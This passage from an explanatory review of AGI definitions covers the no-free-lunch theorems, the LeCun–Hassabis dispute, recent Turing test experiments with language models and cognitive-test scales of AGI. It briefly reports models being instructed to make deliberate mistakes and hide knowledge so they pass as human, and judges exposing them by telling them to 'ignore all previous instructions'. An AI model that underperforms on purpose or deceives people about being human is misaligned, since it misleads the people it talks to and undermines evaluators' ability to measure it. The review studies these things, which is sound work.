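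After Krakauer subtracted the first component, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of it is probably a result of the subtraction itself. When five benchmarks contribute about equally to a component, as these do, subtracting it leaves each model with five scores that add up to roughly zero. Five sets of scores under that constraint correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the models are like. The more interesting results are the pairs that remained positively correlated, which include competition mathematics with graduate science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

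The larger study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), covers 591 models and 12 benchmarks, and its general factor explains about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac suggest that such a factor would be evidence of capabilities beyond narrow specialisation, but they prefer to call it general *achievement* because the benchmarks mostly reflect what a model has already learned.

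Even that may be generous, given what the calculators show. Language models have similar designs, train on overlapping text and come from companies that optimise for the same benchmarks, so correlated scores are just what one would expect. The correlations do make it reasonable to summarise a model's scores on these benchmarks in one number. They give no information about how the model would do on tasks outside the set. (Definitions of AGI that borrow psychologists' lists of abilities are a separate matter, since they compare a single system with people.)

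### Breadth over a stated set of tasks

In everyday use, a general system is one that can do, or learn to do, many different things. The standard mathematical objection to calling any system general comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. They show that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem equally likely. In the version for programs that sort things into classes, given in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), no program does better than random guessing on average.

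Suppose, for example, that a forecaster has seen rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and must predict Thursday. There are 16 possible records of wet and dry weather over four days. If all 16 are equally likely, the three wet days rule out 14 and leave two, one with a wet Thursday and one with a dry one. Either forecast has an even chance of being right. The three days of rain don't help predict Thursday, because the assumption that all records are equally likely removes every connection between one day and the next.

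Majumdar builds a definition of AGI around this dependence on assumptions. To claim that a system is general, one must specify the set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. The system is broad if it has at least a required probability of reaching a required level of performance on a task drawn at random with those frequencies. Majumdar adds further conditions, such as learning from past tasks and coping with small changes to them. Majumdar argues that until these assumptions are specified, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false.

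If a system counts as general when it performs well on average, then whether it is general depends on how often each task occurs. A system that is good at arithmetic and bad at translation would be general if almost all the tasks were arithmetic, but not if almost all were translation. Requiring good average performance under every set of frequencies would remove this dependence, but the system would then have to be good at everything, because one of those sets consists entirely of its worst task.

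A further theorem is weaker than Majumdar's description of it. Majumdar states that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being general, but the proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%. A change that shifts less than four percentage points of the mix cannot push the system over the limit, whatever the new tasks are. An arbitrarily small change can do so only if the system is already at the limit.

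Majumdar's main conclusion is correct but less damaging than it sounds. A car's fuel consumption is also undefined until someone specifies the speed, load and hills. Fuel economy is still real, and buyers can compare cars because regulators settled on standard driving cycles. Two systems can also be compared without the frequencies if one does at least as well as the other on every task on the list. Leike and Hutter's proof rules out such clear winners when the list contains all computable environments, but not when it contains only the things people want done.

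### Whether the world is a random draw of problems

The no-free-lunch theorem would be a strong objection to general intelligence if the problems we face were a random sample of all possible problems. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all methods of searching for the best answer perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set contains every rearrangement of every problem in it. If the problem is to find the highest point on a map, the set must include, for each real mountain range, every possible rearrangement of its altitudes. Igel and Toussaint argue that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be like that. Real mountains have slopes, for example, so walking uphill is usually a good way to search for the highest point.

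*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same case for learning from data. Almost all possible data are patternless. A random string of bits has at most a one in 512 chance of having a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. But real data usually compress a great deal. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, into images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks demonstrably generalised to new cases. In another, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, strongly favoured number sequences with simple rules, and networks of the same type favoured them even before any training.

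One explanation for why a single learner can serve many fields is that the world and the learners share a bias towards simplicity. The history of the technology supports this. Engineers used to write separate kinds of program for tasks such as recognising images and sorting documents, but a single design, the transformer, can now do all of them.

The real world is not a random draw from all possible problems, but Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains why this does not refute the theorem. He treated all problems as equally likely only to compare methods, not to describe the world, and knowing that the world is not a random draw doesn't tell us which method suits it. Wolpert imagines two scientists who test the same set of learning methods on data they have held back. The first adopts the method that did best, and the second adopts the method that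 did worst. Over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. Everyone prefers the first scientist's approach, but that preference rests on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has managed to write down.

Goldblum and colleagues' experiments support an assumption of this kind, but they cannot prove that it will continue to hold. This is David Hume's problem of how past experience can justify beliefs about the future, and Wolpert traces the theorem back to it. The problem applies equally to a chess program trained on past games and a system that learns a thousand trades, so it gives no reason to prefer specialized systems.

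### LeCun, Hassabis and the human case

In December 2025 Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" about general intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Two months later LeCun and three co-authors set out their full position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which holds that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way".

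One argument that human intelligence is not general starts from evolution, which fitted people for the skills they needed to survive. That explains Moravec's paradox, the observation that some of what people find easy, such as walking, is hard for computers, while some of what people find hard, such as chess, is easy for them. A task feels easy to us because our ancestors depended on it, whether or not it is simple. This seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about difficulty. But it shows only that human abilities are uneven, and uneven abilities can still cover a wide range of tasks.

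Next they argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with a computer, and that we admire his play only because other people are even worse. On their view, humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for and poorly outside it.

Chess is an awkward example for those who argue that human intelligence is specialized for the tasks evolution prepared us for. By their own account, chess was never essential to survival, yet millions of people learn to play it tolerably. Machines play it better, but generality is about the breadth of tasks a system can learn, not its level of skill at one of them. Legg and Hutter used chess to make the opposite point, that a change in the rules would leave Kasparov formidable and Deep Blue useless.

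Finally, they argue that the space of possible functions (rules that turn inputs into outputs) is so vast that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of it, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive what we are missing. They are right about the fraction. Almost no rules that turn 300 yes-or-no facts into an answer have a pattern that allows a much shorter description than a table with 2<sup>300</sup> entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But no physical system could represent more than a tiny fraction of these rules, so this limit does not show that people in particular are specialists. Most of the rules we cannot represent also have no pattern to understand.

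According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis replies that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means success across all computable environments. He argues that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. With enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable, which in his view makes it "extremely general".

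A person could plausibly *compute* anything computable, since a patient clerk with unlimited paper can carry out any program by hand. This does not show that human intelligence is general, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could do the same, and nobody considers it a general intelligence. Learning also consists mostly of discovering which program a situation requires, which is much harder than running one. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and add that it would make little difference if it were, because real people have limited memory, time and attention.

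Critics such as LeCun win the exchange with Hassabis, but their own standard is no more useful than his. Hassabis ignores all limits on resources, which makes almost any computer general, while LeCun demands coverage of all possible functions, which nothing achieves. Neither standard distinguishes Kasparov from Deep Blue, and people adopted the word "general" to mark that kind of difference.

A more useful measure of generality is how many kinds of task that have some pattern a mind can learn, in a realistic time, to a level somebody would want. By that standard, people are far more general than a chess computer and probably more general than any other animal, but they are well short of the maximum. They cannot navigate by echolocation as bats do, and no individual lives long enough to become a good surgeon, plumber and composer.

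### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). Such a system could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks beyond human ability. Progress would be measured by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

They reached this by sorting existing definitions by whether the system must be able to do its tasks from the start or only to learn them, and by whether those tasks include anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They favour learning over ready-made performance because they think specialised systems perform better. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one problem, and training a network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them, so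 they would not want the same AI to predict protein shapes and do laundry.

They allow for one exception, a broad system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself. This concedes a lot, because a system can be general even when its parts are specialised. A general hospital treats many kinds of illness even though its surgeons and pharmacists could not swap jobs.

The paper sets three criteria for a good definition: the goal must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. It finds that all the popular definitions fail at least one. It is fair to apply the same criteria to SAI.

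On feasibility, they reject Legg and Hutter's definition using the no-free-lunch theorem and the argument that a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. Legg and Hutter had answered the first point in 2007: the theorem assumes that all environments count equally, but their formula gives simpler ones more weight. The energy argument fails for a similar reason, because an agent can get most of the available score in the simplest environments. What it learns in one environment also often helps in another. Their formula is also a scale, which can be useful even if no agent reaches the top.

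SAI may well be feasible, since people already learn the human part of its range. But the no-free-lunch theorem is about learners, so it still applies when intelligence is defined by adaptation instead of performance. SAI avoids the theorem's limits because useful tasks have structure in common, and a definition of AGI that covers useful tasks avoids them for the same reason.

SAI meets the test of consistency partly because it drops the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reject several definitions for using the human range of abilities as their standard, yet the core of their own is "any task humans can do". Their definition also doesn't quite match their measure, which is speed. A system that became mediocre at every new task within a minute would score very well on speed without ever meeting the definition. One that needed a century of practice to surpass people at everything would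 meet it despite a terrible speed score.

The proposal is weakest on assessment. Speed of learning could be measured in hours, examples or electricity, and a system that already knows half of a task will learn the rest quickly. François Chollet's measure of intelligence, which they name as the closest to theirs, tries to correct for this. They agree that testing every skill one by one would be endless, so somebody has to choose a sample of tasks and decide how much each counts, which are two of Majumdar's blanks.

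Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined, on the grounds that its exact meaning hardly affects their argument, but it does affect whether anyone could test for SAI. Predicting the weather a month ahead and identifying a wasp by its wingbeat may both be beyond unaided people, but an economist and an entomologist might disagree about whether the second is useful. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks. Testing for SAI would take a longer list, and they have not said what belongs on it.

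## Passing as human: the Turing test and its critics

Anyone who defines human-level AI by a list of tasks has to decide what goes on the list. The Turing test leaves that choice to a human judge, who converses in writing with two hidden partners on any subject and then says which one is the machine. Language models passed a standard version of the test in 2025, but hardly anyone concluded that AI had reached human level.

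### What Turing proposed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) opened with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaced it with a party game. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle the question, which Turing considered absurd.

In Turing's original game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from a judge, who has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man plays. He never makes clear whether the machine should pass for a woman or just for a person. In most later versions, a machine and a person each try to convince the judge that they are the human.

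Turing's standard therefore compares two error rates. If judges confuse the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, the machine does well if judges are also wrong in at least 40 out of 100 of its games. In a separate passage, Turing made the famous forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

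In 2014 the organisers of a competition at the University of Reading used this forecast as the pass mark and announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) call this use of the forecast a misinterpretation in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They are right, because judges who are correct 70% of the time are doing much better than guessing.

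Turing accepted that a machine might think and still lose the game, because its thinking could be very different from a person's. He called this objection "a very strong one", but saw no need to worry about it if some machine did play well.

It is less clear what passing the test would prove. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he can hardly have meant the game to answer it. He did expect that by 2000 people would speak of thinking machines without being contradicted. Blay Whitby's *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* argues that Turing never intended an operational definition of intelligence, meaning a procedure for deciding whether something is intelligent. It also argues that he was always careful to write of a "game". But Turing was not always so careful, since he also calls it "our test" and a "criterion" in the 1950 paper.

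Turing expected the test to include demanding questions. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can observe anyone else's feelings, and that we credit other people with thought out of politeness. He then imagined an examiner asking the author of a sonnet why "a winter's day" would not do as well as "a summer's day". He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine as a simple contrivance if it could keep answering such questions satisfactorily.

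### The version that language models passed

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists, began with a simpler game in which each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they reported that judges identified GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as human 54% of the time and real people as human 67% of the time. A machine can do well in this version simply because the judges call almost everyone human. They can't do that when each judge talks to two partners, exactly one of whom is a person.

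Jones and Bergen first released their three-party experiment in 2025 and reported it in full in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The 1,023 games had a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

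Jones and Bergen told all the language models to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them the rules and some recent news. In some games they also gave the models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. For comparison they included ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly looks for key words and turns them into questions. If someone mentions their father, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of him.

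The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge chose the program as the human. Guessing would produce 50%. The last column is from a later experiment with longer games.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
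| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, when the models used the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games, and LLaMa (a Meta model) in 56%. Without the persona, the figures were 36% and 38%.

Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if judges do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. A program can therefore also pass because the judges are careless or there are too few games. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check for carelessness, and judges correctly identified it as the program in 77% of games. The number of games is a bigger problem for LLaMa's result among the students. They judged it to be the human in 45% of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 55%,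 so they may well have had a slight ability to tell it from a person.

GPT-4.5's result is too far above 50% for that doubt to arise. But if a program were indistinguishable from a person, judges would choose it as the human half the time, not 73% of the time. Someone who knew about the 73% could have identified GPT-4.5 in most games by reversing the judges' verdicts. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people behave, and a program can fit that idea better than a real person does. They suggest that the human players might have done as well if they had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

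The judges rarely behaved like Turing's examiner. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either.

### Longer games and stricter judges

Five minutes is very little time, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the games used GPT-5 instead. The median conversation with each partner grew to 22 messages, but judges still could not pick out the human when the program had the persona.

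Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. They followed Turing's description as closely as they could, setting no time limit and running separate games between men and women to get an error rate for comparison. Judges identified the man and woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, about as often as they would by guessing. They identified the computer in 36 of 37, after an average of 14 minutes.

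Temtsin and colleagues blame the five-minute limit for earlier reports of success. The 15-minute games make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the choice of model and instructions probably matters more. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write in formal language, almost the opposite of the slangy persona. When GPT-4o had no persona, Jones and Bergen's judges found it no more convincing than ELIZA.

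A test in Finland allowed still more time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and the spoken language differs markedly from the written one. They also avoided designing a persona themselves. They described the experiment to the model, asked it for suitable instructions, and used what it wrote. Their measure was

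identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided),

which is 1 if every judge is right and 0 if judges do no better than chance. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, giving a ratio of 0.03. The judges' favourite clue had misled them. In 23 of their judgments along the way they took colloquial Finnish as the mark of a person, and only two of those judgments were correct.

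Although the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, judges asked only about five questions each, because every participant was also answering someone else's questions. There were so few games that the result is also compatible with judges who would be right about two times in three in the long run.

Machines do worse in some settings. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. People can also still often tell machines from humans in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly.

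None of these experiments gave expert judges hours to question a machine, a test that Jones and Bergen leave to future work. Experts might not do better. In their games, people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting the machines.

A public bet depends on a test about this strict. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000, payable to charity, that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all, and the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Kurzweil refused to count Eugene Goostman as a winner and, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (Press and Appearances, 2014), expected a long period of dubious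 claims. The bet is still open. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that a machine will pass in time at 85% (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

### Whether passing is enough

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine that survived those 24 hours might still have no intelligence at all. He imagines programmers who write down a sensible reply to everything a judge could type first, then to everything the judge could type next, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the reply stored beside it. It would pass an hour-long test, though it would be no more intelligent than a jukebox. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, so no pattern of answers can guarantee that the system is intelligent.

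Such a machine could never exist, because its table would be too large to store. If a judge made 30 remarks in the hour and had only 1,000 sensible choices each time, the table would need about 10<sup>90</sup> entries. Block's argument still holds, because it is directed against defining intelligence as the ability to pass, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. But the size of the table matters a lot to anyone who treats passing only as evidence of intelligence. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store every conversation it might have, so it must compose its replies in some other way.

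In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. The machine only recites what its programmers told it to say, like a suitor repeating verses that a friend whispers to him. This argument may defend the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, but not the Turing test, because a judge who sees only the text cannot tell whether the machine is reciting or composing.

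John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, objects that running a program can never be enough for understanding. To support this, he imagines himself in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He matches the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other symbols, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese.

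The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that a second mind could then be running in his head without his knowing it. That sounds strange, but so does the idea of memorising such a rulebook. People's intuitions about this differ, and no test score will resolve the disagreement.

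A definition of human-level AI can leave open whether a machine understands anything, and Gubrud's left out consciousness. If the goal is to match people in ability, Searle's room has reached the human level in written Chinese conversation, even if nothing in it understands Chinese.

A more practical difficulty is that the test relies on human judges. Block points out that if their verdicts define thinking, whether a machine thinks depends partly on how gullible they are. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges chose ELIZA over a person in nearly a quarter of games, some because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Passing is good evidence of ability only when judges ask questions that an unintelligent program would get wrong, but most of these judges made small talk.

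### Whether failing shows anything

Turing conceded that a thinking machine might fail his test. Robert French, a cognitive scientist, thinks it almost certainly would if the judges were good enough. He illustrates this with a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that a machine can fly if nobody watching a radar screen can distinguish it from a seagull. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats would all fail this test even though they can fly.

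French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, reviews fifty years of debate about the game. He also proposes a type of question that he thinks would expose any machine that has not lived a human life. For example, a judge might ask the human and the machine to rate "Flugblogs" from 0 to 10 as the name of a new breakfast cereal. People tend to agree that it is a bad name, because of how it sounds and what it reminds them of, even though nobody has learned the answer. A judge who had asked ordinary people a hundred such questions beforehand could compare their ratings with those of the human and the machine. French argues that only something with a body and a history like ours would have the same associations.

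Language models have weakened this argument because they learn many human associations from text. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. The climbers' test is some evidence for French, because the model failed on exactly the topics that require a body. None of these experiments tested French's stricter version, in which judges first try their questions on other people. Even if French is right, a machine that fails questions about cereal names might still be able to do everything people want from it.

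Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argue in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that passing the test is "not a sensible goal" for AI and that loyalty to it was damaging the field. One of their complaints is that the test rewards the imitation of human faults. Turing anticipated this in his own paper, where a sample answer to the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Later in the paper he says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

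Recent experiments support this complaint. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to make frequent grammatical errors. The instructions for the Finnish test, written by ChatGPT, state that the aim is "not to appear intelligent or helpful" and recommend forgetting details and avoiding "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". Jones and Bergen's judges were especially accurate when they chose a partner as the human because it did not know something. A more knowledgeable model must conceal more to pass as human, so improving a model's abilities could lower its score.

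Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style cannot explain the whole result, because a program that wins half its games has to seem more human than half the people it meets. That is true, but Hayes and Ford thought seeming human was a poor goal. Jones and Bergen come close to this view themselves, suggesting that the test is best understood as a measure of humanlikeness.

### Why it was not the finish line

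The experiments did show that, with a suitable persona, a program can take a stranger's place in a short written conversation without the other person being able to tell. Jones and Bergen think such programs could take over parts of jobs that consist of brief exchanges, and could be used to deceive people on a large scale. Many researchers had doubted that any machine would manage this soon. Turing said in a 1952 broadcast that it would take at least 100 years.

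But the scores are a poor measure of general ability. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA can do almost nothing. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points without giving it any new knowledge of the world.

Researchers had also largely given up the test as a formal benchmark before the result came in. CHIA, a research centre in Cambridge, notes in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) that this happened years ago, although the habit of measuring AI against people survived. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, says the test cannot reliably detect AGI and proposes a new one. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had earlier suggested testing whether an AI can make money. A few people gave the result more weight, and a 2026 comment in *Nature* cites it among the evidence that AI is already at the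 human level.

Some sceptics who dismissed the pass probably did move the goalposts, but Turing wanted questions that could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and a few minutes of small talk cover hardly any of them. To cover them properly, a judge would need days, a long list of questions and a way to mark the answers. In such a test, it would matter little whether the machine was pretending to be a person.

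## Matching people on cognitive tests

Psychologists have spent more than a century building mental tests with agreed scoring methods. Several groups of researchers now want to use that work to define human-level AI. They would list human mental abilities, test a system on each one and compare its results with people's, so a system that did arithmetic badly on purpose would not get a better result.

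### Levels of performance

"Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates systems on performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which they reach a given standard. The table shows the paper's levels above zero, with its own examples from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
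|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

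"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but under the rule it would have to match nine in ten people who can draw.

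To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the best chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues called them Emerging AGI. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still found no system above Emerging.

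The scale is useful partly because it shows that some people who disagree about AGI are talking about different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues place their definition at the Emerging level and OpenAI's, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, at the Virtuoso level.

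The table has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. A program that had mastered every board game and a program that could do half of all office work would each have to go in one column or the other. Their scale has six steps: no ability, one task, a family of related tasks, several different domains, most domains of human thought, and all of them. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is on the second step.

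They are right about the table. The definition behind it is less rigid, since a "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower. Their own steps also depend on how somebody divides thought into domains. For example, counting mathematics as five domains instead of one may change whether a system covers "most" of them.

More importantly, Morris and colleagues neither list the tasks nor say how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, because no person is good at everything. A system that reaches the skilled median on 85 of 100 tasks would be Competent AGI if the required number were 80, but still Emerging if it were 90.

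### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which nearly all major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people large collections of mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory puts the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

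Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this into ten domains worth 10 points each. They chose equal weights to reward breadth but accept that other weights could be reasonable. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
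| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
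| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain score is a sum of marks for narrower abilities. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It got half marks for discovering patterns and none for inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. In retrieval, it earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for not making things up. One question that tests for making things up is about Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never happened. Neither model scored anything for storing memories, because each forgot everything when a session ended.

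GPT-5's total of 57% is the share of a marking scheme that one set of graders judged it to have satisfied. It does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of people or has 57% of a person's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and expect that different people may arrive at different totals.

A score of 100% is also higher than most well-educated adults would get. The sample questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score means mastering everything tested, which is more than having a college degree. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier proposals, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. That is a serious omission in a definition of *human-level* AI. If graduates typically scored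 85%, for example, a system that scored 90% would outperform most of the people it is meant to match but still not count as AGI under this definition.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives human scores for a few separate benchmarks. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than guessing. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will close most of these gaps, and that only storing memories needs a breakthrough, about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and has become more confident in that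 forecast after seeing newer models.

The published total scores are out of date. The Hendrycks and colleagues project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the much-quoted 57% is the score for GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. Todd expects GPT-5.4 in a good harness would do better, especially at memory, but highly doubts it would reach 100%.

There is evidence of progress on parts of the list. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles whose rules the solver must discover, under on-the-spot reasoning. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI's interactive third version with a standard harness, and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests. These scores are relevant to only a few of the 43 points GPT-5 lost, and they don't show whether Astra can remember new information, such as a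 person's name, from one day to the next.

### Adding up the scores

A single total needs a rule for combining the domains. GPT-5's scores in the ten domains, as percentages of the marks available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their plain average is 57%. Their minimum is 0%, and so is their geometric mean (the tenth root of the scores' product), because one score is zero.

The average allows strength in one domain to make up for weakness in another. This is odd for abilities that depend on each other, though reasonable for school marks. An assistant who forgets every client overnight, for example, would not do the job better by improving at calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

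Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a total that penalises imbalance. The method uses a family of averages,

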